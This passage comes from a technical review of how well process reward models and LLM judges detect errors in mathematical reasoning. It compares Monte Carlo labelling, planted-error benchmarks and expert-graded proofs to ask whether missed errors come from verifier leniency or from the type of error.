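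This procedure doesn't check whether the step itself is valid. Suppose, in the earlier example where the letters A to J repeat in order, a solution states that the pattern repeats every 12 letters. If the question asks for the 65th letter, all eight continuations can use the wrong period and still reach the right answer, E. The false statement then gets a perfect label, which trains the PRM to score it highly.

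A wrong step can also get a good label when the continuations only occasionally recover from it. Suppose each continuation has a 10% chance of ignoring or repairing the error. The probability that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

so hard labelling marks the wrong step as correct more often than not. Now take a perfectly sound step in a problem so difficult that the model reaches the answer from there only 10% of the time. It has the same 57% chance of being labelled correct. With 64 continuations instead of eight, both steps would almost always count as correct. More sampling gives a better estimate of the chance of success, but that chance is the same for the sound step and the wrong one.

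Requiring more successes doesn't solve the problem, because it penalises sound steps in hard problems. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues raised the required number, their PRMs got worse at finding errors. They conclude that Monte Carlo labelling trains PRMs more to predict whether a solution will succeed, as a "value model" does, than to judge whether the current step is correct.

Variants that use less computation have the same weakness. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how one of them, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error, testing a step in the middle of the solution to decide which half to search next. If the continuations recover from an early error, the search moves to the later half and never returns to the error. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)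 notes that Monte Carlo estimates still depend on the final answer, and describes a newer method, PRIME, that derives its step rewards from final-answer labels without a separate labelling stage.

### What the choice of labels does to a verifier

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Math-Shepherd is an existing public dataset of Monte Carlo labels. The two middle columns show results on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection in ProcessBench.

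| Source of labels | First error found | Error-free solution accepted | F1, all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because the team used the same 860,000 solutions for both. Switching from Monte Carlo labels to a judge's labels nearly doubled the share of first errors found and greatly reduced false rejections. The human labels came from a different, smaller set of solutions, so their advantage may have other causes too.

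The Math-Shepherd PRM was extremely lenient, as one would expect from a verifier that learned to accept flawed steps. But the PRM trained on the team's own Monte Carlo labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. This may be because sound steps in hard problems are often labeled as wrong when the model that writes the continuations can't finish the problem. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a verifier too strict as well as too lenient.

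The label explanation also makes a sharper prediction. If Monte Carlo labels teach tolerance of errors that end well, a PRM trained on them should do especially badly on flawed solutions with the right final answer, and a PRM trained on human labels shouldn't. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report both PRMs' results on such solutions. Setting them beside the results for all flawed solutions gives the following rates of finding the first error:

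| Collection | Math-Shepherd labels, all flawed | Math-Shepherd labels, right answer | Human labels, all flawed | Human labels, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 18.9% | 9.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 28.2% |

The results fit the prediction well. The Monte Carlo PRM's success rate drops by 40% to 70% when the final answer is right, while the other PRM's barely changes. If errors in right-answer solutions were simply harder to see, both rates should have dropped. The samples are modest (94, 161 and 259 right-answer solutions), and the Monte Carlo PRM caught only a few of the errors, but the pattern is the same in all three collections. This is probably the best evidence that something other than the type of error determines which errors a verifier misses.

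Better labels help a lot. The team had an LLM judge check the Monte Carlo labels and kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the first error. In their first test, this filter discarded about 60% of the data without making the PRM worse than one trained on the judge's labels alone. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they eventually released, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It still found only 53.9% of the errors on average in solutions that reached the right answer, and every older open PRM in the comparison found fewer than half.

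The way developers choose between PRMs can also encourage leniency. In a common test, the PRM picks the best of several solutions, and the pick counts as a success if its final answer is right. With eight solutions per problem, the team's Monte Carlo PRM did best on this test (65.9%) and the PRM with human labels scored a point lower, even though the latter was better at finding errors. Rejecting a solution that has a right answer but faulty reasoning can only lower a PRM's score on this test. Four of the PRMs that the team examined gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step more than 40% of the time, which suggests that they were mostly judging the answer.

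### Right answers that rest on wrong reasoning

Labels of this kind do more damage the more often wrong reasoning ends in a right answer. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with competition experience examined solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 olympiad-style questions. The models answered 117 correctly, but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 58. On the questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

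The graders counted guessing a general rule from a few examples as an error. That standard is fair for a proof, but it produces a higher error rate than counting only false statements would. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* used a looser standard that let annotators ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. On problems from the AIME, an American math competition, it reports flawed reasoning in 16.0% of one small model's correct answers, and in 25.9% of those from a related model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer.

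That difference fits the idea that rewarding answers encourages bad reasoning, but it rests on very few solutions, about 4 flawed out of 25 and 7 out of 27. The stronger finding is that right answers with flawed reasoning became more common as the problems got harder, as Zheng and colleagues also found across the ProcessBench collections. Monte Carlo labels are therefore likely to be least trustworthy on hard problems, where people most need a verifier.

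### Scores that hardly depend on the question

A PRM trained to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer may learn to reward coherence instead of checking each step, because coherence is easier to judge and coherent solutions are usually right. Experiments by Xu and colleagues indicate roughly how well a reward model can perform this way.

They had a 7-billion-parameter math model write 16 solutions to each problem and used a small PRM to pick the best. The model's average accuracy was 64.4% without the PRM and 66.5% with it. When they showed the PRM only the solutions, without the question, accuracy was still 66.1%, so the PRM kept about four-fifths of its benefit.

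The loss was larger with a weaker solver. Using a reward model that scores whole solutions to choose among eight of the solver's attempts raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2%, but only to 32.2% with the question removed. With a PRM from the same developers, removing the question lowered accuracy somewhat less, from 33.0% to 31.1%.

These models can rank solutions fairly well with no question at all, but when they are given one, they evidently detect mismatches between it and the solution. When the researchers paired the solutions with the wrong question, accuracy in the second experiment fell to 24.0%, slightly below what the solver achieved alone. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the scores a lot.

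A verifier like this would accept any error that leaves the solution coherent, not only a miscount like the one in the ball problem. However, the experiment used the PRM's last-step score to choose between whole solutions, so it doesn't show how well the PRM judges a single step without the question.

### Whether a verifier must be able to solve the problem

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the intuitive idea that a verifier can't check solutions to problems it can't solve. Each of 15 general models solved problems and judged both its own solutions and those of the other models. The mathematical part used 2,347 problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, so the results concern whole solutions, not individual steps.

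Overall, better solvers were also better judges. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy rose with solving ability at first, then levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, as problems got harder, the judges rejected more correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no consistent trend. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's. If their own answer is wrong, they reject a correct solution. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. A judge that can't solve a problem won't necessarily accept errors, because its own wrong answer will often differ from a wrong solution's answer too.

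The strength of the model that wrote the solution had a much larger effect on missed errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that weak models more often contradict themselves, whereas strong models may miss a case early on and then reason consistently. This supports the difficulty explanation, in that some errors are harder to detect. It also gives some support to the other view, because a missed case is an omission and is hard to detect partly for that reason.

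Models that are better at solving problems can even be more likely to accept wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 21 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems. The better solvers were more accurate judges overall, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. A strong solver's remaining errors presumably look plausible to a judge that reasons similarly.

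Pandit and colleagues had the three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions check their own work. For nearly every solution, the model judged a larger fraction of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

But if a judge approves every step, the fraction of steps it judges correctly will equal the fraction that are correct. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything. If 80% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge could score 85% while missing three-quarters of the errors. Models can evidently check some of what they failed to solve, but this comparison doesn't measure how much.

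### What stricter settings should do

If leniency is the main cause of missed errors, a stricter setting should reduce the misses of every type by about the same proportion. The invented verifier misses 40 of 100 counting errors and 100 of 1,000 algebra slips, so a setting that removes a third of its misses should then leave about 27 missed counting errors and 67 algebra slips. If the verifier is particularly weak at counting, the same overall reduction might leave 38 counting errors and 55 algebra slips, because a verifier that never recounts gets no evidence that a count is wrong, however strict its setting.

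The proportions don't have to match exactly, because a new threshold changes the verdict only on steps that score between the old threshold and the new one. But if nearly all the missed miscounts score 0.95 while the missed algebra slips score around 0.6, that difference between the two kinds of error would support the other view.

Zhou and colleagues' steering experiments come close to this test, but they report only the total number of mistakes, not the number of each type. To settle the question, researchers need many errors of each type and must know each error's type in advance. The easiest way to do this is to plant the errors.

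## Whether detection differs by type when errors are planted

Planting a few hundred errors of each kind makes it easy to measure how often a verifier misses each one. If verifiers have trouble detecting particular kinds of error, a single verifier's miss rates should differ widely between kinds and be highest for miscounts and omissions. If verifiers miss errors mainly because they are lenient, a lenient verifier should miss every kind at roughly similar rates.

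### Sums were harder to check than counts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, built an early test of this sort, called EIC-Math, from two collections of word problems. They had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step was wrong in one of nine ways, with 200 cases of each type. The types included calculation errors, counting errors, missing steps, faulty unit conversions and steps that contradict earlier ones. The test required models to detect whether a solution contained an error, find the wrong step, identify the type of error and correct it. Each task included a verdict on whether the solution contained an error, and averaging those verdicts gives a detection rate for each type.

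GPT-4, the best model in the comparison, noticed only 68.1% of the calculation errors but more than 93% of every other type, including 95.5% of the counting errors and 93.5% of the missing steps. GLM-4, the runner-up, also did worst on calculation errors, noticing 46.8% of them compared with 83.9% of the counting errors.

These models are long out of date, but the result is some evidence against the claim that counting is a special weakness. It is consistent with a broader version of the claim, since catching a wrong sum also takes recalculation, as it did in the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

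Grade-school problems may not be enough to show whether detection differs by error type. They usually name the few things to be counted, so a wrong count may visibly contradict the question. But in the ball problem where the 2023 PRM missed an error, the checker had to work out what to count. A missing step should also be easier to notice in a short solution to a simple problem than in a long proof.

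Three evaluators checked 180 of the 1,800 cases and found that 92.5% met the requirements, which suggests that about 135 of the full set did not. GPT-4 missed only about 64 of the 200 calculation errors. If many of the faulty cases were labeled as calculation errors but contained no error, they could therefore explain much of the gap, though nothing in the paper suggests that they were.

All 1,800 solutions were also meant to contain an error, so a model that always answered "there is an error" would have scored 100%. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, detected 67.5% of the calculation errors, nearly as many as GPT-4. But it corrected only 4% to 7% of the errors in the two collections, compared with 81% to 88% for GPT-4, so many of its detections were probably guesses.

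Missing steps were the hardest type of error to name. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked models for the type of error, the models said that something was wrong in 76.3% of the solutions with a missing step, but gave the right type in only 2.9%. Putting "missing step" first in the list of options didn't help. GPT-3.5 most often called a missing step a calculation error, which would lead someone repairing the solution to look for an arithmetic mistake that isn't there. A verifier that only has to reject bad steps doesn't need to name the error.

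### Eight kinds of error in longer solutions

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested trained PRMs as well as LLM judges, and used harder problems. GPT-4o planted errors in fully correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' hand-labelled dataset, with a separate prompt for each type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases, with about 750 for each of eight error types and another 165 cases with only correct solutions. The average solution has 13 steps, two of them wrong.

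A redundant step does work that the solution doesn't need. Circular reasoning returns to an earlier step or assumes what it is supposed to show. A missing condition is a premise or assumption that the argument depends on but omits. A wrong-domain step applies a rule outside the domain where it holds. A deceptive step looks right but contains a small alteration, and a confident false statement is a falsehood in an overconfident tone.

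The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 values, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. The F1 for wrong steps combines the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags with the share of its flags that are right. Because most steps are correct, a verifier that approved every step would score about 46. ProcessBench also uses the name F1, but for a different measure.

The trained PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy, 52.9 on circular reasoning, 54.4 on missing conditions and 64.2 on confident false statements, with the other types in between. On the first three, they did only slightly better than a verifier that never objects. The best judges, o1-mini and a thinking version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8 over all types, compared with 83.8 for human volunteers. The PRM averages are rough because the scores of two Skywork PRMs on four of the types differ by more than 20 points between the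 paper's tables. With the lower scores, the average for circular reasoning falls to 49.9.

The share of wrong steps a verifier caught is easier to interpret, since subtracting it from 100% gives the miss rate. The table shows that share for the strongest PRM in the comparison and for GPT-4o, which also planted the errors.

| Planted error | Average position of first wrong step | Caught by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Caught by GPT-4o |
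|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 7.8 | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 4.9 | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Missing condition | 6.2 | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Deceptive step | 8.3 | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| False statement | 8.0 | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Contradiction between steps | 9.1 | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Wrong-domain rule | 6.8 | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Confident false statement | 11.4 | 64.1% | 56.5% |

The PRM caught confident false statements more than two and a half times as often as missing conditions. It accepted about 94% of the correct steps in both groups, so a difference this large is hard to explain by general leniency. GPT-4o had a smaller gap in the same direction, and it failed to catch missing conditions more often than any other type.

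An error's position in the solution could explain some of the gap. Song and colleagues found that PRMs are better at catching later errors, and the confident false statements came much later than the missing conditions. But the PRM caught 58.7% of the wrong-domain errors, which came almost as early as the missing conditions. The proprietary judges, including GPT-4o, did about equally well at every position.

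Redundancy is a poor test of error detection, however often verifiers catch it. In one of the benchmark's examples, a solution works out that 1.50/1200 is 0.00125, then repeats the division to check it. The second calculation is correct, and many teachers would approve of it, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Song and colleagues point out that training data for PRMs often label redundant steps "neutral", so a PRM that accepts them is arguably doing what its developers trained it to do. GPT-4o caught most of the redundant steps, but it also rejected a third of the good steps in those solutions.

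The benchmark defines circular reasoning as a form of redundancy, but one example contains a real fault. The problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes x + 1 for x², and concludes that the assumption is verified. The answer is right, and the algebra would have proved it without the assumption. A verifier that checks only whether each equation is true would find little wrong with this solution.

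### How much leniency explains

The same benchmark also provides some of the best support for the rival view, because some verifiers flag so few steps that they will miss most errors of any type. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% and caught 13.0%.

Even so, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B's detection rate varied by error type, from 33.5% for confident false statements to 7.1% for missing conditions and 1.2% for redundant steps. So leniency seems to set the overall miss rate in these models, with large differences between error types.

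Comparing the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a rough substitute for the test with a stricter setting. The 72-billion-parameter version is a little stricter than the 7-billion one and presumably better at mathematics. It missed 32% fewer wrong-domain errors and 27% fewer contradictions, but only 7% fewer missing conditions. These reductions would be much more even if the two versions differed only in leniency.

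The difficulty with missing conditions may be partly specific to mathematics. Song and colleagues also planted errors in physics, chemistry and biology problems. In mathematics, the larger Qwen PRM scored 18 points lower on missing conditions than on confident false statements. In the three sciences, the gap was less than 8 points. The model still scored lowest on redundancy in all of them.

### Whether the ranking repeats

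*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the purpose of the faulty step. It groups 20 types of error into six categories: restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering information, deducing, verifying and combining results. GPT-4o again planted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded cases that looked implausible or didn't match the intended type, which left 2,995 flawed solutions. The scoring follows PRMBench.

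Redundancy was again hard to detect when a step combined earlier results. On these steps, o3-mini scored 72.0 on redundant conclusions and about 87 on contradictory or unsound ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 69.6 on redundant conclusions and at least 85 on the other two types. In deductive steps, redundant premises were not the hardest type for either model.

The results for omissions were just as uneven. Both models scored lower when a deduction lacked a premise than when it reached an invalid conclusion (73.9 against 81.4 for o3-mini, and 66.6 against 72.2 for the PRM). But when the solution was breaking the problem into parts, both scored slightly higher on an incomplete breakdown than on an unsound one, so omissions aren't always harder to detect.

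One of the benchmark's examples suggests that a PRM may miss an omission at first but catch its consequence later. In a differential-equation problem, step 2 fails to substitute a known point to find the constant C, so C stays undetermined for the rest of the solution. The PRM passed step 2 but rejected step 5, where the consequence appeared. Scored step by step, the PRM missed the omission, but a person using it would still have received a warning about the solution.

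Nearly all the models did worse on errors in restating the problem, breaking it up and gathering information than on errors in the other three categories. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few steps of those kinds. The position of the errors may also matter, since the first wrong step came on average between steps 1.5 and 3.1 in the three harder categories and between steps 5.4 and 7.2 in the others. The researchers also found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tend to flag errors later than they occur, which would lower their scores most on early errors.

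The verifiers varied widely in leniency here too. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 90.8% of correct steps and caught 42.9% of wrong ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 22.7% and caught 93.0%. Skywork's high catch rate is weak evidence that it can find errors, because it also rejected most of the correct steps.

In *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*, Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved the test to mathematics, geometry and science questions that include pictures. Their benchmark, PRMBench-V, uses most of PRMBench's error types and adds misreadings of the picture. A clear advantage over the other benchmarks is that GPT-4o planted all nine types of error in solutions to each of 907 questions, so no type is tested on harder questions than another.

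The researchers told each prompted judge which type of error to look for. For each trained PRM, they counted the lowest-scoring steps as flagged, up to the number of wrong steps in the solution. If a solution had two wrong steps, for example, the PRM's two lowest-scoring steps counted as flagged, however high their scores were. The table gives the average share of wrong steps found.

| Planted error | Gemini 1.5 Pro (told the type) | URSA-RM-8B (PRM) | MM-PRM (PRM) |
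|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 79% | 23% | 16% |
| Circular reasoning | 87% | 50% | 16% |
| Missing condition | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| Deceptive step | 67% | 64% | 61% |
| False statement | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Contradiction between steps | 74% | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong-domain rule | 88% | 10% | 13% |
| Confident false statement | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| Misread picture | 67% | 53% | 58% |

The ranking of error types only partly matches the one from PRMBench. The PRMs again did well on confident false statements and badly on redundancy. But wrong-domain rules were the hardest type for both PRMs here and the easiest for Gemini, although Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B caught them fairly often in PRMBench.

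The PRM columns bear directly on the dispute over leniency because each PRM's lowest-scored steps were flagged, without a threshold. A PRM could therefore miss errors only by giving its lowest scores to the wrong steps, not by scoring too generously overall. URSA-RM-8B still found between 10% and 65% of errors, depending on their type. This is good evidence that the type of error itself affects detection, at least for these two small PRMs.

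The results for missing conditions fit the leniency view better. Without a threshold, the two PRMs found missing conditions only 9 to 16 percentage points less often than confident false statements, compared with a gap of 40 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in PRMBench. A missing condition may often lower a step's score, but not by enough to cross the usual threshold. If so, a stricter threshold would catch some of the omissions. This is only a guess, because the models and questions differ between the two benchmarks.

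Gemini's column has a different problem, which is that Gemini was given a description of the type of error to expect, and a verifier in ordinary use is not. Chan and colleagues repeated the test on the open judges without this hint, and counted a case as correct only if the judge flagged every wrong step and no others. The accuracy of InternVL-3-78B, one of the best open models, fell from 69% to 39% on wrong-domain rules and from 26% to 5% on redundancy. The hint made no difference on missing conditions, where its accuracy was 13% either way. Some types therefore look easy mainly because the judge is told what to look for.

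All these rates come from old models. The newest in the three benchmarks, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, are from 2025. Current models would probably catch more of the planted errors, but they may not have improved equally on every type.

### Naming the error before scoring the step

If detection differs by error type, training a PRM to recognise types might help. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* with a 7-billion-parameter model called PathFinder-PRM. The model processes each step twice. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error (bad arithmetic or algebra, a misused formula or an invalid inference) and whether it contains a consistency error (a conflict with the question or an earlier step). It then scores the step given those two predictions.

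PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on about three times as much data. To see where the improvement came from, the researchers trained versions without parts of the method. Merging the two error categories into one lowered the score only to 67.3, while removing the separate error-detection stage lowered it to 64.9.

Looking for errors before scoring the step therefore helped, but distinguishing the two kinds of error made almost no difference. Using two broad categories is a weak test of whether finer ones would help, and neither category targets omissions. The separate error-finding stage raised the score on contradictions by about 6 points and on missing conditions by less than 1. The larger Qwen PRM likewise improved on errors visible in the text but improved little on omissions.

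### How planted errors differ from natural ones

GPT-4o planted the errors in all three of the newer benchmarks, so they are not independent tests. When their rankings agree, the agreement may partly reflect how GPT-4o writes a "missing condition" or a "deceptive step". Human reviewers checked about 10% of PRMBench and judged over 92% of the alterations acceptable. Several hundred cases in the full benchmark could still be bad, and an acceptable case can still have doubtful labels on individual steps.

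PRMBench can mark a verifier wrong for accepting a true statement, as one published case shows. The problem asks for a product of four terms containing cosines, and the correct value is 1/8. GPT-4o altered the solution by inserting a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. The formula is irrelevant, but the solution states it correctly, and the benchmark labels that statement as an error. The benchmark also labels as wrong a later, true remark that the detour "doesn't help us compute the original product". The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 accepted both statements and lost credit for them. It also missed a real mistake in the detour, where the solution treats the sine of 45° as 1.

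The types also overlap. PRMBench defines wrong-domain rules and confident false statements as special kinds of false statement, and a confident false statement differs from an ordinary one only in tone. The lists also give little information about what a checker has to do to find the error. None of the three newer benchmarks has a category for miscounts, so they can't show whether the errors in the ball problem and the repeating sequence are a kind that PRMs often miss. EIC-Math has such a category, but only for simple word problems.

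There is good reason to expect planted errors to be easier to catch than natural ones. A natural error has usually escaped detection by the model that made it, whereas a planted error is written deliberately and may stand out. Later steps can also reveal a planted error if they aren't adjusted to fit it, though well-adjusted steps may hide it. In EIC-Math, models found errors more easily when the solution stopped at the wrong step than when it continued to an answer.

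The available results don't establish whether planted errors are easier or harder for PRMs to detect than natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught about 39% of the wrong steps in PRMBench on average, even with redundancy and circular reasoning left out. Its developers reported a higher rate, 53.9%, for natural errors in ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer, and PRMs tend to do poorly on such errors. However, the two benchmarks use different problems and scoring, and some of the steps PRMBench labels as errors are true statements.

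Skill at catching planted errors also doesn't reliably transfer to natural ones. PathFinder-PRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the planted errors of PRMBench, but scored 69.5 on the natural errors of ProcessBench, four points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematical model, so the reversal probably comes from their training. If the ranking of two verifiers can reverse on natural errors, the ranking of two error types by difficulty might too. A missing condition may be easier or harder to notice when GPT-4o removed it from a finished solution than when a strong model failed to include it while writing a proof.

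## Which errors strong models miss in real proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when a strong model checks a proof that another strong model got wrong by itself, which tests with planted errors can't show. Its VerifierBench contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for university-level and doctoral-exam problems. Reviewers with doctoral-level training judged each proof from beginning to end.

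### What counts as a flawed proof

The reviewers marked both fatal errors, which break the whole argument, and recoverable errors, which are local faults that a small correction would repair. They kept reading after the first error because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the real failure.

In one example, the proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up a sign convention, which is easy to fix. The fatal error comes in step 9. By then the proof has shown that only a circle could be the shortest, and it concludes that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since any larger number n is smaller than n². A label that recorded only the first error, as in ProcessBench, would have recorded the sign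 error in step 5.

A proof counted as valid only if it had no errors of either kind, so some of the "invalid" proofs contain nothing worse than a notation slip. Accepting one of those does little harm.

The proofs are also harder to judge than average. Kong and colleagues had Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a mid-sized open model, check each candidate proof several times and kept the plausible ones on which its verdicts varied. Judges, especially Intern, would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary mixture of proofs.

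### Strict judges and lenient judges

The judges saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. The last column of the table gives a stricter score that also depends on the judge's reasons.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
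| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 |

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected almost none of them but accepted more than 60% of the invalid ones.

These two could be about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones and differ only in strictness. Signal detection theory offers a rough check. Suppose a judge's impression of proof quality follows a bell curve, with the same spread for valid and invalid proofs. The judge's ability to tell them apart is then

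d′ = z(share of valid proofs accepted) + z(share of invalid proofs rejected)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. The figures in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 for GPT-5.5-xhigh, 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.4 for Intern. On that assumption, most of the difference between these judges is strictness, which is good support for the leniency view. It isn't true of every model, since GPT-5.2 accepted 66.9% of valid proofs and rejected 65.0% of invalid ones, a d′ of only 0.8.

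### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

A judge can reject a flawed proof by objecting to a step that is correct. To detect this, Kong and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each judge's written reasons with the reviewers' comments. Its assessments agreed with human experts' assessments 96.7% of the time.

A judge that rejected a proof scored a full point if it found the first fatal error and every smaller error before that error. It scored 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed some smaller ones or raised a few false alarms, and 0.5 if it missed the fatal error. A judge that accepted an invalid proof scored zero.

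GPT-5.5-xhigh's score fell from 73.3 to 55.1 under this scheme, so its average rejection earned about 0.75. It may have found the fatal error every time and missed only lesser faults, or it may have got half its rejections entirely right and missed the main flaw in the other half. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a proof, but its average rejection earned about 0.92, so it had usually found the real problem when it did.

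GPT-5 shows a similar gap on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions described earlier. Pandit and colleagues report that it found something wrong in 93.7% of the flawed solutions but named the first wrong step in only 62.7%. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which had GPT-5 judge every step in the first task but name a single step in the second. Taking the first error from its step-by-step verdicts instead raised its F1 from 69.7 to 75.7.

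### The proofs that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted

Kong and colleagues sorted the invalid proofs that two of the judges accepted. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | Fewer misses by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 | 49% |
| Computational error | 15 | 32 | 53% |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 | 69% |
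| Misread problem | 11 | 33 | 67% |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 | 21% |
| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 | 64% |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Other | 2 | 7 | |
| Total | 112 | 251 | 55% |

An unjustified leap is a substantial intermediate result stated without proof, often with a word like "clearly". An incomplete argument leaves out a case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or stops too soon. In one misreading, the condition |x| > M became x > M, which excludes all the large negative numbers. Computational errors cover mistakes in algebra, calculus and counting, so there is no separate figure for miscounts.

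A proof with a wrong reference might cite step 4 for an equality established in steps 2 and 3. The mathematics is right, so many of these 11 acceptances were probably harmless.

A judge that lists a substantive error generally counts as rejecting the proof, so in most of these acceptances the judge either missed the error or didn't treat it as worth listing. By contrast, in some of the partial-credit grading that Gonzalez and colleagues studied, judges identified a fatal flaw and still gave generous marks.

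Unjustified leaps make up 46% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false acceptances, but this figure doesn't show how often the model misses them. The overall rejection rates imply that a little over 400 of the 888 proofs were invalid, but Kong and colleagues don't report how many of those contained each type of error, so the miss rate for each type can't be calculated.

We don't know the total number of errors of each type, but we can still compare the two judges' miss rates. Both judged the same proofs, so the ratio of their misses for each type is also the ratio of their miss rates. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed about half as many leaps and about half as many computational errors as Intern. Changing only a judge's strictness should produce roughly equal reductions like these.

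Incomplete arguments fell further, by 69%. When Song and colleagues planted missing-condition errors in solutions, the larger Qwen PRM was barely better than the smaller one at catching them. Omissions seem to persist much less with a strong model that reasons before it answers, though the counts are small and the two tests define omissions differently.

The comparison also gives upper bounds on GPT-5.5-xhigh's miss rates. Intern missed 45 proofs with incomplete arguments, so there were at least that many, and GPT-5.5 missed at most 31% of them. The same calculation gives at most 47% for computational errors and 51% for leaps. These bounds assume that a proof accepted by both judges went into the same category each time. The true rates could be much lower and in a different order.

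### Which omissions matter

GPT-5.5-xhigh also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often rejected a proof for omitting a routine step or for a harmless choice of notation. In one example of this mistake, a judge rejects a valid argument about stability because the argument uses a standard approximation without deriving it.

The same model therefore objected to harmless gaps and accepted serious ones. Making it stricter would lead it to accept fewer serious gaps but object to more harmless ones. It needs to be better at judging whether an omitted step is routine or is the part that needed proof, which depends on knowing how a complete proof would go.

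An experiment with planted errors suggests that a reference solution and a marking scheme help models grade proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put errors into 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. Agreement between two experts was 0.76.

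However, the average benefit of the extra material was only 0.06, partly because some smaller models did worse with it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't follow the reference solution.

### Avoiding an error and noticing it

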